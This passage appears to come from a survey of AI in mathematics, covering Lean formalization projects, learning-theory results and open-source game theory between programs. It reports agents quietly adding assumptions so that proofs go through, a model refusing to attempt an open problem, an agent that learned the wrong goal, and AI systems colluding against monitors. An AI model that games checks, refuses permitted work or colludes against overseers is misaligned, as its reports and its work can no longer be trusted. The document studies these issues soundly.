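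In the Lean code, this looks just like what Ilin spent days trying to prevent. In both projects the agent got stuck and added an assumption. The assumption about β was necessary, while most of Claude's 42 were not, and it takes someone who understands the mathematics to tell the difference. One solution is to declare the assumptions openly. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), a later project on related equations, mentions a formalization of a simple quantum field theory that at first assumed three classical results without proving them. Its makers disclosed all three as placeholders, and proofs have since replaced them.

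The agent had trouble with details that mathematicians hardly notice. In one case it failed completely because Lean treats real numbers and non-negative real numbers as different types, and the proof needed to convert one into the other. It succeeded once the workflow dealt with the conversion in advance. Liu and colleagues report the length of the code and the number of people involved, but not their hours or the cost of computing.

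### Proofs that others can use

A sequel to Ilin's plasma project formalizes Grothendieck's vanishing theorem from algebraic geometry. The theorem states that a space's cohomology groups, which are algebraic objects attached to it, are all zero beyond the space's dimension. Reservoir's *Clawristotle*, the Lean package page for both projects, lists the sequel at 5,061 lines, 35 days and about $15,000 at pay-per-use prices. It has half as much code as the plasma formalization but cost more than twice as much, so the number of lines is a poor measure of how much work a formalization takes.

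*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) describes a Lean expert's review of proofs written by Claude Code. People had written the formal statement themselves and given the model a textbook proof to follow. Every proof was valid, but the expert found the model much better at proving the goal in front of it than at "deciding what objects should exist".

*When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) describes some of the faults in Claude's work. At one point the natural lemma was that two objects A and B are equal, but Claude proved only that B is zero if A is zero. This was enough for the theorem but of little use to anyone else. Claude also redefined things already in Mathlib under new names.

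In *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, Tao (2026) sorts formal proofs into levels of quality. The lowest is a bare proof, which shows that a theorem is true but is hard to reuse, and the highest belongs in a permanent library. A bare proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem holds, but a field that lacks basic definitions in Lean needs code that others can build on.

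Some larger projects leave the definitions to people from the start. In the formalization of Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing theorem, which Ilin describes, human experts wrote about 22,000 lines of definitions and statements. Gauss, an agent from the company Math Inc., then added about 160,000 lines of proof in three weeks.

By the summer some models needed much less supervision. On 31 July a mathematician asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize their algebra paper, *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). The model worked day and night for eight days and covered almost the whole paper. On the second day it found two arguments with gaps that several AI reviewers had missed when they read the paper in prose. But on 9 August a comparison with the manuscript showed that parts of the main theorem still rested on extra assumptions, the same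 problem Ilin had struggled with in March. Removing the assumptions took further work.

### Working in prose

Many mathematicians use AI without Lean and check its output themselves. *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025) describes a typical routine with GPT-5. The researchers supplied a problem and a proof strategy, and the model suggested an outline and filled in steps. Its output contained gaps and errors, so they verified every detail and either fixed these or sent them back to the model.

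Some papers now record what the models contributed. *Chowla's non-vanishing conjecture over $\mathbb{F}_q(T)$* (2026), a number theory paper, credits GPT-5.5 with parts of the proof of one theorem and GPT-5.6 Sol with parts of the proof of a lemma. The researchers rewrote both. The paper also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with an "elegant trick" in another theorem, replacing a function that takes only the values 0 and 1 with a polynomial that agrees with it. According to the paper, all the new ideas came from the researchers, who had been developing them since 2019.

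In other work, the main idea came from an AI. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, study sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {6, 10, 15} or the primes. One way to measure the size of such a set is to add up 1/(a log a) over all its members a. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every member is at least x, this total is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Lichtman, one of the paper's authors, had proved the best earlier bound, about 1.399.

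The new method grew out of a suggestion in the output of GPT-5.4 Pro. It starts with a number n and divides it by a randomly chosen prime power. Each power of a prime p that divides n is chosen with probability log p / log n. For example, 12 goes to 4 with probability 44%, and to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each. Repeating the step gives a path on which each number divides the one before. Such a path can contain at most one member of the set, because no member divides another.

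Suppose a random path passes through each number a ≥ x with probability at least 1/(a log a). Then the average number of members on the path is at least the total we want to bound. This average is at most 1, so the total is too. The proof constructs random paths whose probabilities are close enough to these to settle the conjecture.

Mathematicians seem to have overlooked this method since Erdős started the subject in 1935. Alexeev and colleagues used it, with varying amounts of AI help, to prove several other conjectures and to shorten the proof of a known theorem. People supplied some of the surrounding theory. Tao, a coauthor, conjectured that a slightly different way of weighting the numbers would fit the random process exactly. George Lowther proved that such a weighting exists, and Barreto and Will Sawin independently found a formula for it.

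Records like these help to assign credit. They don't show how much time AI saved, or how often the same models failed to produce anything useful on other problems. In his August essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao considers what AI can do in terms of expense, human supervision, success rate and quality. Ilin measured expense and supervision, and the expert review of the Grothendieck project examined quality. We can't get a success rate from any of these projects, because each is a single piece of work that went well enough to write about.

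### Has AI made Terence Tao faster?

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* (2026), an interview released on 20 March, Tao said that the papers he writes now would take him five times longer without AI. The extra time would go on plots, code, numerical experiments and deeper literature searches, most of which he would once have left out. A paper like the ones he wrote in 2020, without these extras, would not take him much less time now. He said AI had made his papers "richer and broader, but not necessarily deeper", and that he still did the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper.

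He was already fairly positive about the tools. OpenAI quotes him as saying at a conference that month that AI in mathematics and theoretical physics now "saves more time than it wastes". But he told the podcast that when people tried AI systematically on Erdős's problems, it solved perhaps 1% or 2% of them.

His assessment of what AI can do soon changed. On 21 June, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, he reported that AI was completing almost every formalization task in his number theory network within hours. Only weeks earlier, similar tasks had taken skilled volunteers weeks. This is the closest any of these accounts comes to a before-and-after comparison, though the volunteers' weeks include the time a task waited for someone to claim it. The AI proofs were also hundreds of lines longer than human ones, and reading and organizing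 them had become the bottleneck.

By October Tao was writing about an "era of proof abundance". In his lecture slides *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) says that people with enough computing power can now solve many open problems fairly quickly, and increasingly often without any special expertise. He adds that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive computing effort.

Tao doesn't seem to have given a new estimate of his own productivity. In November he advised students at Harvard to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose. FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* reports that Tao now leaves most of his coding and literature searches to AI and does the mathematics himself. In March he was doing the hardest mathematics himself because AI hadn't sped it up, but by November his reason was that he didn't want to lose the skill.

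## What has AI contributed to learning theory?

AI has helped people formalize known theorems of learning theory in Lean, and it has settled several of the field's open problems. Most of this work concerns how well performance on training data predicts performance on new data.

### Training error and test error

A learning algorithm chooses a hypothesis, which is a rule for making predictions, from a set called a hypothesis class. A loss function scores each prediction, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The training error is the average loss on the examples the algorithm learned from, and the test error is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Developers can calculate the training error but care about the test error. A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the gap between the two.

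Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm sees n = 10,000 independent examples. For one hypothesis fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a gap larger than ε at no more than 2e^(−2nε²). But the algorithm chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data, and it might choose one that did well by luck. The bound therefore has to hold for all 1,000 at once. The chance that at least one of them has a large gap is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 2,000e^(−20,000ε²). This step is called the union bound. Setting the total to 5% gives

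ε = √(ln 40,000 / 20,000) ≈ 0.023.

So with 95% confidence, a hypothesis that is wrong on 10% of the training examples will be wrong on between 7.7% and 12.3% of new ones. A million hypotheses would raise the gap only to 3.0 percentage points, because the gap depends on their number only through its logarithm.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bagnall and Stewart formalized a generalization error bound in Rocq in 2019 and applied it to small neural networks.

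### Infinitely many hypotheses

The union bound gives nothing useful for an infinite class, such as all the straight lines that could separate two groups of points. Rademacher complexity replaces the number of hypotheses with a measure of how well the class can fit noise. For each of n examples, toss a coin to get +1 or −1, then find the function in the class whose values match these random signs best. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average quality of the best match over all 2ⁿ patterns of signs:

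R̂ = average over signs s of sup_f |(1/n) Σ s_k f(x_k)|

Here sup_f, the supremum, is the largest value over all functions f in the class, or the least upper bound if no value is largest. Averaging R̂ over random samples gives the Rademacher complexity R. For functions that take only the values +1 and −1, R is 1 if the class can reproduce every pattern, and about 0.008 for 10,000 examples if the class has a single function.

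Sonoda and colleagues formalized the standard bound. If all the functions lie between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function's average on the sample is within

2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

of its true average. Taking the functions to be losses gives a generalization bound.

The proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample from the same source. Swapping an example with its counterpart doesn't change any probabilities, so the proof can insert random signs. This shows that the largest gap is at most 2R on average. Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 2b/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality the largest gap is rarely much larger than its average.

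The team also proved that R̂ is at most 1/√n for linear functions whose weight and input vectors have length at most 1. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this gives a gap of at most 0.045. There are infinitely many such functions, and the bound holds in any number of dimensions.

### When the largest gap has no probability

The probability that the largest gap exceeds 0.045 is defined only if the set of samples with such a gap is measurable. This causes no difficulty for a countable class, meaning one whose members can be put in a list. But if the class has one hypothesis for every real number, the set can fail to be measurable even when each hypothesis is well behaved. Textbooks usually skip this issue, but a proof in Lean must include an argument that deals with it.

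Sonoda and colleagues first proved the bound for countable classes, then extended it to classes whose functions vary continuously with their parameters. In such a class, the supremum over all real parameters equals the supremum over the rational ones, which are countable. The argument also needs a topological condition, which the usual models satisfy but which, as far as the researchers know, standard textbooks don't emphasize.

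The measurability condition matters, at least in theory. Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is another measure of a class's flexibility: the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite and the measurability condition holds, any learner that picks a hypothesis fitting all its training data will eventually have low test error. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues, 2026) showed that this guarantee can fail without the measurability condition, even when the VC dimension is 1.

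The construction uses a long chain of ever larger sets of numbers between 0 and 1. Each set has probability zero, but every measurable set that contains all of them has probability one. The learner looks at the numbers labelled "yes" and guesses the smallest set in the chain that contains them. If the correct label is always "yes" and all the training examples belong to sets in the chain, the guess fits every training example but has a test error of 100%, however many examples there are. These samples can't be dismissed as rare, because every event that contains them all has probability one.

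Earlier versions of this counterexample relied on the continuum hypothesis or another assumption beyond the usual axioms of mathematics, but Campos and colleagues needed only those axioms. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to test ideas and draft proofs, which they then revised. Their result doesn't rule out a different learner that succeeds on the same class.

### A library of learning theory

Sonoda and colleagues worked for more than two years, mostly by hand. Early language models produced code for an outdated version of Lean. From mid-2025 the models could handle routine tasks such as converting between types of number, but they still couldn't reliably write whole proofs.

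Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*, gave AI a much larger role. Their project appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML under the title *AI4SLT*. They studied what Mathlib already contained, designed the proofs and divided them into lemmas. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, then wrote the Lean proofs. The result took about 500 hours of supervised work and is about 30,000 lines long, with more than 1,000 theorems and lemmas and no `sorry` or added axioms.

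One of the main theorems, Gaussian Lipschitz concentration, is about functions of many independent random numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve. If moving the input a distance r changes the function's value by at most Lr, then the chance that the value is t or more away from its mean is at most 2e^(−t²/(2L²)), regardless of the number of inputs. For example, a vector of a million such numbers has a length of about 1,000, and the chance that its length is 4 or more away from the mean is below 0.07%. The formal proof starts with an inequality about coin tosses, uses the central limit theorem to extend it to one bell-curve variable, and then generalizes it to any number of them.

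Another, Dudley's entropy integral, bounds the expected supremum of a random quantity X over an infinite set. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the set, let D be the set's diameter, and let σ measure how much X varies between nearby points. Under suitable conditions,

E[sup X] ≤ 12√2 · σ · ∫₀ᴰ √(ln N(ε)) dε.

The proof approximates the set by a few widely spaced points, then by more points half as far apart, and so on. Each stage has more points to control, but the steps between one approximation and the next are shorter. Adding the contributions of all stages gives the integral.

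Zhang and colleagues combined these theorems to bound the error of least-squares regression. For linear regression with noise variance σ², r independent input features and n examples, the average squared prediction error is at most C₁σ²r/n with high probability, for a constant C₁. Doubling the data therefore halves the bound. They also bounded the error when there are more features than examples and the sum of the absolute values of the weights is limited. This bound depends on the number of features only through its logarithm.

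Writing the proofs in Lean exposed conditions that textbooks tend to leave out. The general regression theorem needs certain suprema to have finite expectations and a set of functions at a particular distance from the true one to be non-empty. Lean defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, so without the extra conditions an inequality between expectations might be formally true but meaningless. The omissions don't make the textbooks' conclusions wrong. Most classes that people use meet the conditions automatically, and the theorem on linear regression doesn't have to assume them.

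That theorem has a different problem. On paper, C₁ and a second constant, C₂, which determines how high the probability is, are fixed numbers meant to work for every regression problem. But the Lean statement printed in the February preprint fixes the data, the noise level and the estimator before claiming that suitable constants exist. Read literally, it allows different constants for every problem, so one can make C₁ large enough for the claim to hold for any estimator, however bad. The proof may well supply fixed constants, but the statement doesn't require them. Moving "there exist C₁ and C₂" to the front would fix this.

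It is hard to tell how much time the AI saved. Sonoda and colleagues spent half a year on the groundwork for their own version of Dudley's theorem, which suggests a large saving. But the theorems differ, and the later project may have benefited from earlier work. Zhang and colleagues say they built their library from scratch, whereas Sonoda and colleagues say it started from existing code, including their own. Sonoda and colleagues do accept that the two proofs of Dudley's theorem are independent.

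### Does more data always help?

In 2019 Tom Viering, Alexander Mey and Marco Loog gave simple cases in which a learner's average performance gets worse with an additional training example. In all of these cases the model was misspecified, meaning that it could not represent the true distribution of the data. They asked whether performance always improves with more data if the model is well specified, and singled out the basic case of fitting a bell curve with a known mean and an unknown variance.

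In *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Sellke and Yin (2025) proved that the expected error of the usual variance estimate, the average squared distance from the mean, falls with every new example. They measured the error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. By their formula, the expected error is infinite for one or two examples, 0.82 for three, 0.36 for four and 0.07 for ten.

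Sellke and Yin asked an unreleased version of GPT-5.2 Pro the one-dimensional question, and it returned a correct proof for any number of dimensions. The public version also proved the theorem on its first attempt, without seeing the earlier proof. It then reproduced the paper's other core results in response to three short follow-up questions, such as "what about reverse KL?". Sellke and Yin checked the proofs, edited the text and wrote the introduction, but contributed no proof ideas. They found one mathematical mistake, an inequality pointing the wrong way, which didn't affect anything else.

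The prototype also showed, unprompted, that each new example helps less than the one before. The paper settles the question for several standard families of distributions, but not for well-specified models in general.

### Does AdaBoost always cycle?

AdaBoost is a learning algorithm that combines many weak rules into a strong one. It gives each training example a weight and picks the rule that does best on the weighted examples. It then raises the weights of the examples the rule got wrong, and repeats. In small cases the weights settle into a repeating cycle. At the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in 2012, Cynthia Rudin, Robert Schapire and Ingrid Daubechies asked whether this always happens.

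Wang (2026) showed in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* that AdaBoost doesn't always settle into a cycle, using a counterexample with 2,500 training examples and eight rules. The counterexample joins two small learning problems, A and B. After a while, AdaBoost's updates come in blocks of five, with each block applied to whichever problem is further from a certain cycle. A block on A shrinks its distance from the cycle to about 31% of what it was, and a block on B shrinks its distance to about 45%. To keep the two distances in balance, about 40.26% of the blocks must be on A. The exact proportion is irrational, but in a repeating pattern it would be a ratio of whole numbers, so the weights can't settle into a cycle.

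GPT-5.4 Pro produced the construction after about two weeks of work and more than a hundred prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 often refused to attempt the problem because it recognized that the problem was open, but it was more useful as a critic. It read GPT's attempts in fresh conversations and suggested what to try next. In its fifth summary, it proposed either building a counterexample from two systems like these or proving that no such counterexample could exist. The human side chose the counterexample and told GPT to pursue it.

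Wang counts 133 prompts to GPT-5.4 Pro and 64 hours of waiting for its answers, and estimates that the output would have cost about $1,250 at pay-per-use prices. Checking the result took over a month, longer than finding it. A computer algebra program verified the finite calculations in exact arithmetic, and people checked the rest of the argument. The first version needed 10³⁰ training examples. Later conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reduced this to 2,500 and simplified the proof.

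### Compressing a training set

Suppose a learner has to find a rectangle, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains all the positive examples in a plane and none of the negative ones. The smallest rectangle around the positive examples works, and at most four of them determine it: the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest. Those examples are enough to reconstruct the rectangle and recover the label of every other training example.

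Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced this idea, called sample compression, in 1986. They proved that a learner whose hypothesis depends on only a few of its examples will generalize well. They also asked whether every class of finite VC dimension d allows compression to a number of examples that depends only on d. Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a fixed multiple of d is enough. In 2016, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved the first bound that depends only on d, and it grows exponentially with d.

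*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) reduced this to about d² log² d. A group of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the result autonomously. Warmuth and Moran both co-wrote the paper.

In the new scheme, the sender and receiver agree in advance on an ordered list of all hypotheses. The sender transmits some training examples without using their labels. The receiver groups together the hypotheses that label all of these examples the same way, and takes the first hypothesis in each group. The sender also transmits a smaller number of labelled examples, which the receiver uses to calculate a weight for each chosen hypothesis. A weighted vote among the chosen hypotheses gives the correct label for every example in the original training set.

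The hard part is choosing the unlabelled examples. The first hypothesis in a group might be a bad one that agrees with better ones on the examples sent so far. The proof adds examples in rounds to separate bad hypotheses from good ones. Each round either completes the selection or increases the entropy of the grouping, a measure of how widely the weight is spread across the groups. The entropy has an upper limit that grows slowly with the number of examples, so the process must stop. The conjecture that a multiple of d is enough remains open.

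### Who chose the questions?

People posed all three of these problems years before an AI solved them. In newer work, researchers often define a notion themselves and then ask a model for proofs. *Relatively Smart II* (2026) reports that the researchers chose the definitions and questions, and asked GPT-5.6 Pro to prove one of the main theorems. The model first proved a bound that was weaker by a logarithmic factor, then removed the factor in later exchanges. It also helped build a counterexample for another theorem, but the researchers had to correct serious flaws in several of its suggestions.

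In *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested an important step of the proof, but its first version was impractically slow, worked for only one loss function and was hard to understand. The model fixed the slowness after further prompting. The researchers extended the argument to other loss functions and made it much shorter by finding a connection to another part of learning theory. For *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026), the researchers found one construction with GPT-6 Astra and did the rest of the work themselves.

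In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both failed to prove the main theorem of *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) in informal tests that gave them only its statement. The researchers, who already had a proof, then gave GPT-5.5 Pro a list of hints and removed them one by one to see which it needed. This led to a shorter proof.

### Why learning theory suits AI provers

Learning theorists agreed on their basic definitions decades ago. VC dimension dates from around 1970 and the standard definition of learnability from the 1980s. Many open problems are about whether one formula can replace another in a bound, or whether an example with certain properties exists, so a prover can work on them without deciding how to define learning. Some answers are also easy to test. For example, anyone can run AdaBoost on Wang's table of +1s and −1s, although a finite run can't prove that the weights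 never settle into a cycle.

The field also draws on many parts of mathematics, which may favour a model trained on a wide range of texts. The compression proof uses entropy, game theory, linear programming and an idea from voting theory. All of these were already known, but nobody had combined them in this way.

### What the theorems leave out

Theorems like these are often far from describing the neural networks people train. For example, large networks can fit even random labels, so the Rademacher complexity of the class can be 1, which makes the bound on the gap at least 2. This gives no information, because averages of numbers between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2 anyway. Useful bounds for networks need further restrictions, such as limits on the size of the weights. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, the package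 page for Sonoda's library, still lists the relevant estimates as future work.

Learning curves are another example. In double descent, a network's test error can rise and then fall again as the network gets larger or trains for longer. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), the error peaks when there are about as many parameters as training examples. Sellke and Yin call such findings "largely orthogonal" to their theorem, which varies the amount of data and assumes that the model can represent the truth exactly.

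Learning theorists also usually ignore constant factors, which can be enormous. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) settled how fast the best possible learner's error falls when no hypothesis is perfect, but its bound includes a factor of 200 million. Even for a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect hypothesis, the bound needs about 1.6 billion examples to guarantee an error rate below 100% at 95% confidence. The compression proof has similar constants, and for VC dimension 1 it allows the sender to transmit about two billion examples. Both results answer the theorists' questions, but neither gives a usable guarantee for a typical training set.

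The most important limitation for AI safety is probably that generalization bounds assume new examples come from the same source as the training data. Even a perfect bound would not have revealed the problem with the agent that learned to move right instead of getting the coin, because both strategies succeed on levels like those it trained on.

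## Can AI help prove how programs that read each other's code will behave?

Open-source game theory studies games between programs that can read each other's source code. It has exact definitions and, since 2022, a published list of ten open problems, so it is one of the easier parts of agent foundations for an AI prover to work on. In 2026 researchers settled some of the open problems and formalized much of the field in Lean, with AI agents writing most of the Lean code.

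### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more than cooperating. Two players who each maximize their own score therefore end up with 1 point each when they could have had 2. Players who meet repeatedly can avoid this outcome by punishing defectors, but here they play only once.

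Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. One simple entry is CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. If both players submit CliqueBot, neither can gain by switching to another program, because CliqueBot would defect against it. But if one player adds a comment to the code or rewrites it in another language, both programs defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever, unless they sometimes acted without simulating.

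*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot's proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. This is enough to reason about programs, because one can encode source code as a number. FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. This is because it cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent will too, and Peano arithmetic doesn't prove false statements.

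When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, both copies cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. This outcome is harder to see because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and the other's choice depends on the same kind of search. The reasoning seems circular, so one would expect both searches to fail and both copies to defect. Critch (2016) put a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that all of them either gave the wrong answer or had an invalid argument for the right one.

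### Löb's theorem

Slepnev's result follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if Peano arithmetic or a stronger system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.

Everything the system proves is true, so "if P is provable, then P" holds for every statement P. But by Löb's theorem, the system can prove this about its own proofs only for statements P that it already proves. For example, if it proved "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5, which is false.

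Let P be the statement that both copies of FairBot cooperate. Suppose P has a proof. Then there is also a proof that the second copy cooperates. The first copy searches through all possible proofs, so it finds this one and cooperates. The second copy cooperates for the same reason, so P is true. This argument relies only on the code of the two programs, and Peano arithmetic can formalize it. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem it proves P, so both programs find the proof they are looking for and cooperate.

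The argument never assumes that the two programs have the same code, so it also works for versions of FairBot in different programming languages.

The same argument can't show that both defect, because it would have to get from "it is provable that both defect" to "both defect" within Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. Even given a proof that both defect, ruling out a proof of cooperation requires assuming that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove contradictory statements, and Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove this about itself.

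The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", and a standard construction produces such sentences in arithmetic. We assume that the system proves "if P is provable, then P" and want to show that it proves P.

1. Suppose L is provable. By checking the proof line by line, the system can also prove that L is provable. Since L amounts to "if L is provable, then P", the system can then prove P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
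2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P. Together with step 1, this gives "if L is provable, then P".
3. That is what L states, so the system has proved L.
4. The system can check this proof too, which shows that L is provable. By step 2, P follows.

FairBot's one weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get 3 points. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

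### Proofs of limited length

FairBot can search forever, so it isn't a practical program. Critch limited the length of the proofs it considers to k characters, and it defects if it finds no proof within that limit. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, renamed this version DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Later work calls it DupocBot:

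```
def DupocBot(k, opponent):
    if there is a proof of at most k characters
       that opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly, because a proof may exist but be too long for the programs to find. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length. Suppose P(k) is a statement about a number k, and the system proves that, for every k, if P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then P(k) is true. Then the system can prove P(k) for every k above some threshold, with proofs short enough for the programs to find. This works because one general argument covers all values of k, and applying it to a particular k requires writing down k, which takes few symbols. If the limit is a trillion characters, k has only 40 binary digits. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, and fits within it once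 k is large enough.

Two copies of DupocBot therefore cooperate if k is large enough, but nobody has calculated how large k must be. Levine lists this as an open problem for mathematicians and suggests starting with a table of the smallest k that works for simple programs.

The theorem can also lead to defection. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions exchanged, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. For large k, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though CupodBot appears friendlier than DupocBot and never exploits its opponent. Each copy defects if there is a short enough proof that they both defect, and by the theorem such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues suspect that something similar can happen to institutions. Two organizations that cooperate only because they don't know each other well enough to predict defection might begin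 to defect once they become more transparent to each other.

The result doesn't require exact logic. Critch and colleagues also considered a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If q is at least one half and k is large, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98% when q is 99%.

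People's intuitions about these games are poor. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two copies of DupocBot would do, and about 95% wrongly predicted defection. Running the programs is impractical because the proof search, in its simplest form, goes through every string of up to k characters, and the number of strings grows exponentially with k. The search would end quickly if it started with the right proof, but someone would have to find that proof first. For now, the only reliable way to learn what the programs do is to prove it, and AI can help with that.

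### A first formalization

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), a workshop paper at ICML, formalizes nine such programs in Lean. People wrote the proofs of the outcomes by hand for the 45 possible pairings, which include each program playing against itself. The researchers then built an AI pipeline on top of this library that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into Lean-checked theorems about how the strategy plays. The pipeline autonomously reproved 40 of the 45 outcomes.

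This 89% success rate covers a complete set of theorems, so it is more informative than an account of one successful project. But the pipeline was proving results that people had already proved, using a library that people had built for the purpose. The pipeline could save a lot of work as researchers add programs, since the nth program requires n more proofs. Someone would still have to check that the Lean version of each new strategy matches its description.

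### Exchanging cooperation and defection

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) presents a much larger formalization. The workshop paper is probably an earlier stage of the same project, because in September Levine credited Duclaux and colleagues with a Lean formalization that had a similar pipeline. Duclaux and colleagues are worried about collusion. Some plans for controlling AI rely on one system to check another, which won't work if the two cooperate against the people in charge. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple model of such collusion.

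One of their main results determines what happens when DupocBot plays against CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had left this question open but conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. An intuitive argument for this is that the two programs are mirror images, so they should make opposite choices, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

But Critch and colleagues pointed out a gap in the argument. Exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. If the proof system represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a proof that a program outputs 0 might be slightly shorter than the corresponding proof for 1. One program's search could then succeed where its mirror image's search fails.

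Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by designing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of Peano arithmetic, two new constants c_C and c_D for the actions, and the axiom

(c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0).

According to this axiom, one action is 0 and the other is 1, but either could be 0. The system also contains a copy of the axiom with c_C and c_D exchanged. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

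Exchanging c_C and c_D throughout any proof in this system gives a proof of the mirror-image statement with the same length. The axioms of Peano arithmetic don't mention the constants, so they stay the same. The new axiom turns into its copy, which is also an axiom, and each logical step is still valid. So if one program searches for a proof of a statement and another searches for a proof of its mirror image, with the same limit on proof length, either both searches succeed or both fail.

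Statements in arithmetic can refer to a program only through the number that encodes its source code. If a statement about DupocBot contains this number, exchanging the constants c_C and c_D won't change the number, so the new statement will still be about DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by a formula that contains both constants, so that exchanging them turns the formula for DupocBot into the formula for CupodBot.

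To finish the proof, suppose that DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b when they meet. Exchanging C and D in both programs turns each into the other, so CupodBot must now play the opposite of a. But this is the same game with the players listed in the other order, so CupodBot still plays b. Therefore b is the opposite of a. Since DupocBot is unexploitable, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The table gives the outcomes for large k, with the left-hand program's action first. The result for DupocBot against CupodBot holds for every k.

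| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| CupodBot | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof that fits within the limit.

Duclaux and colleagues claim this result only for their own proof system. Critch and colleagues allowed any system that meets a few general conditions, so their conjecture could still fail for a system that treats the two actions unequally. The restriction seems mild, because there is no obvious reason to care which action is labeled 0 in a proof system.

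### An "easy" example with the wrong answer

Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID, a program meant to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. In an exercise marked "easy", they ask what DIMCID does against CooperateBot. They answer that both cooperate, which seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

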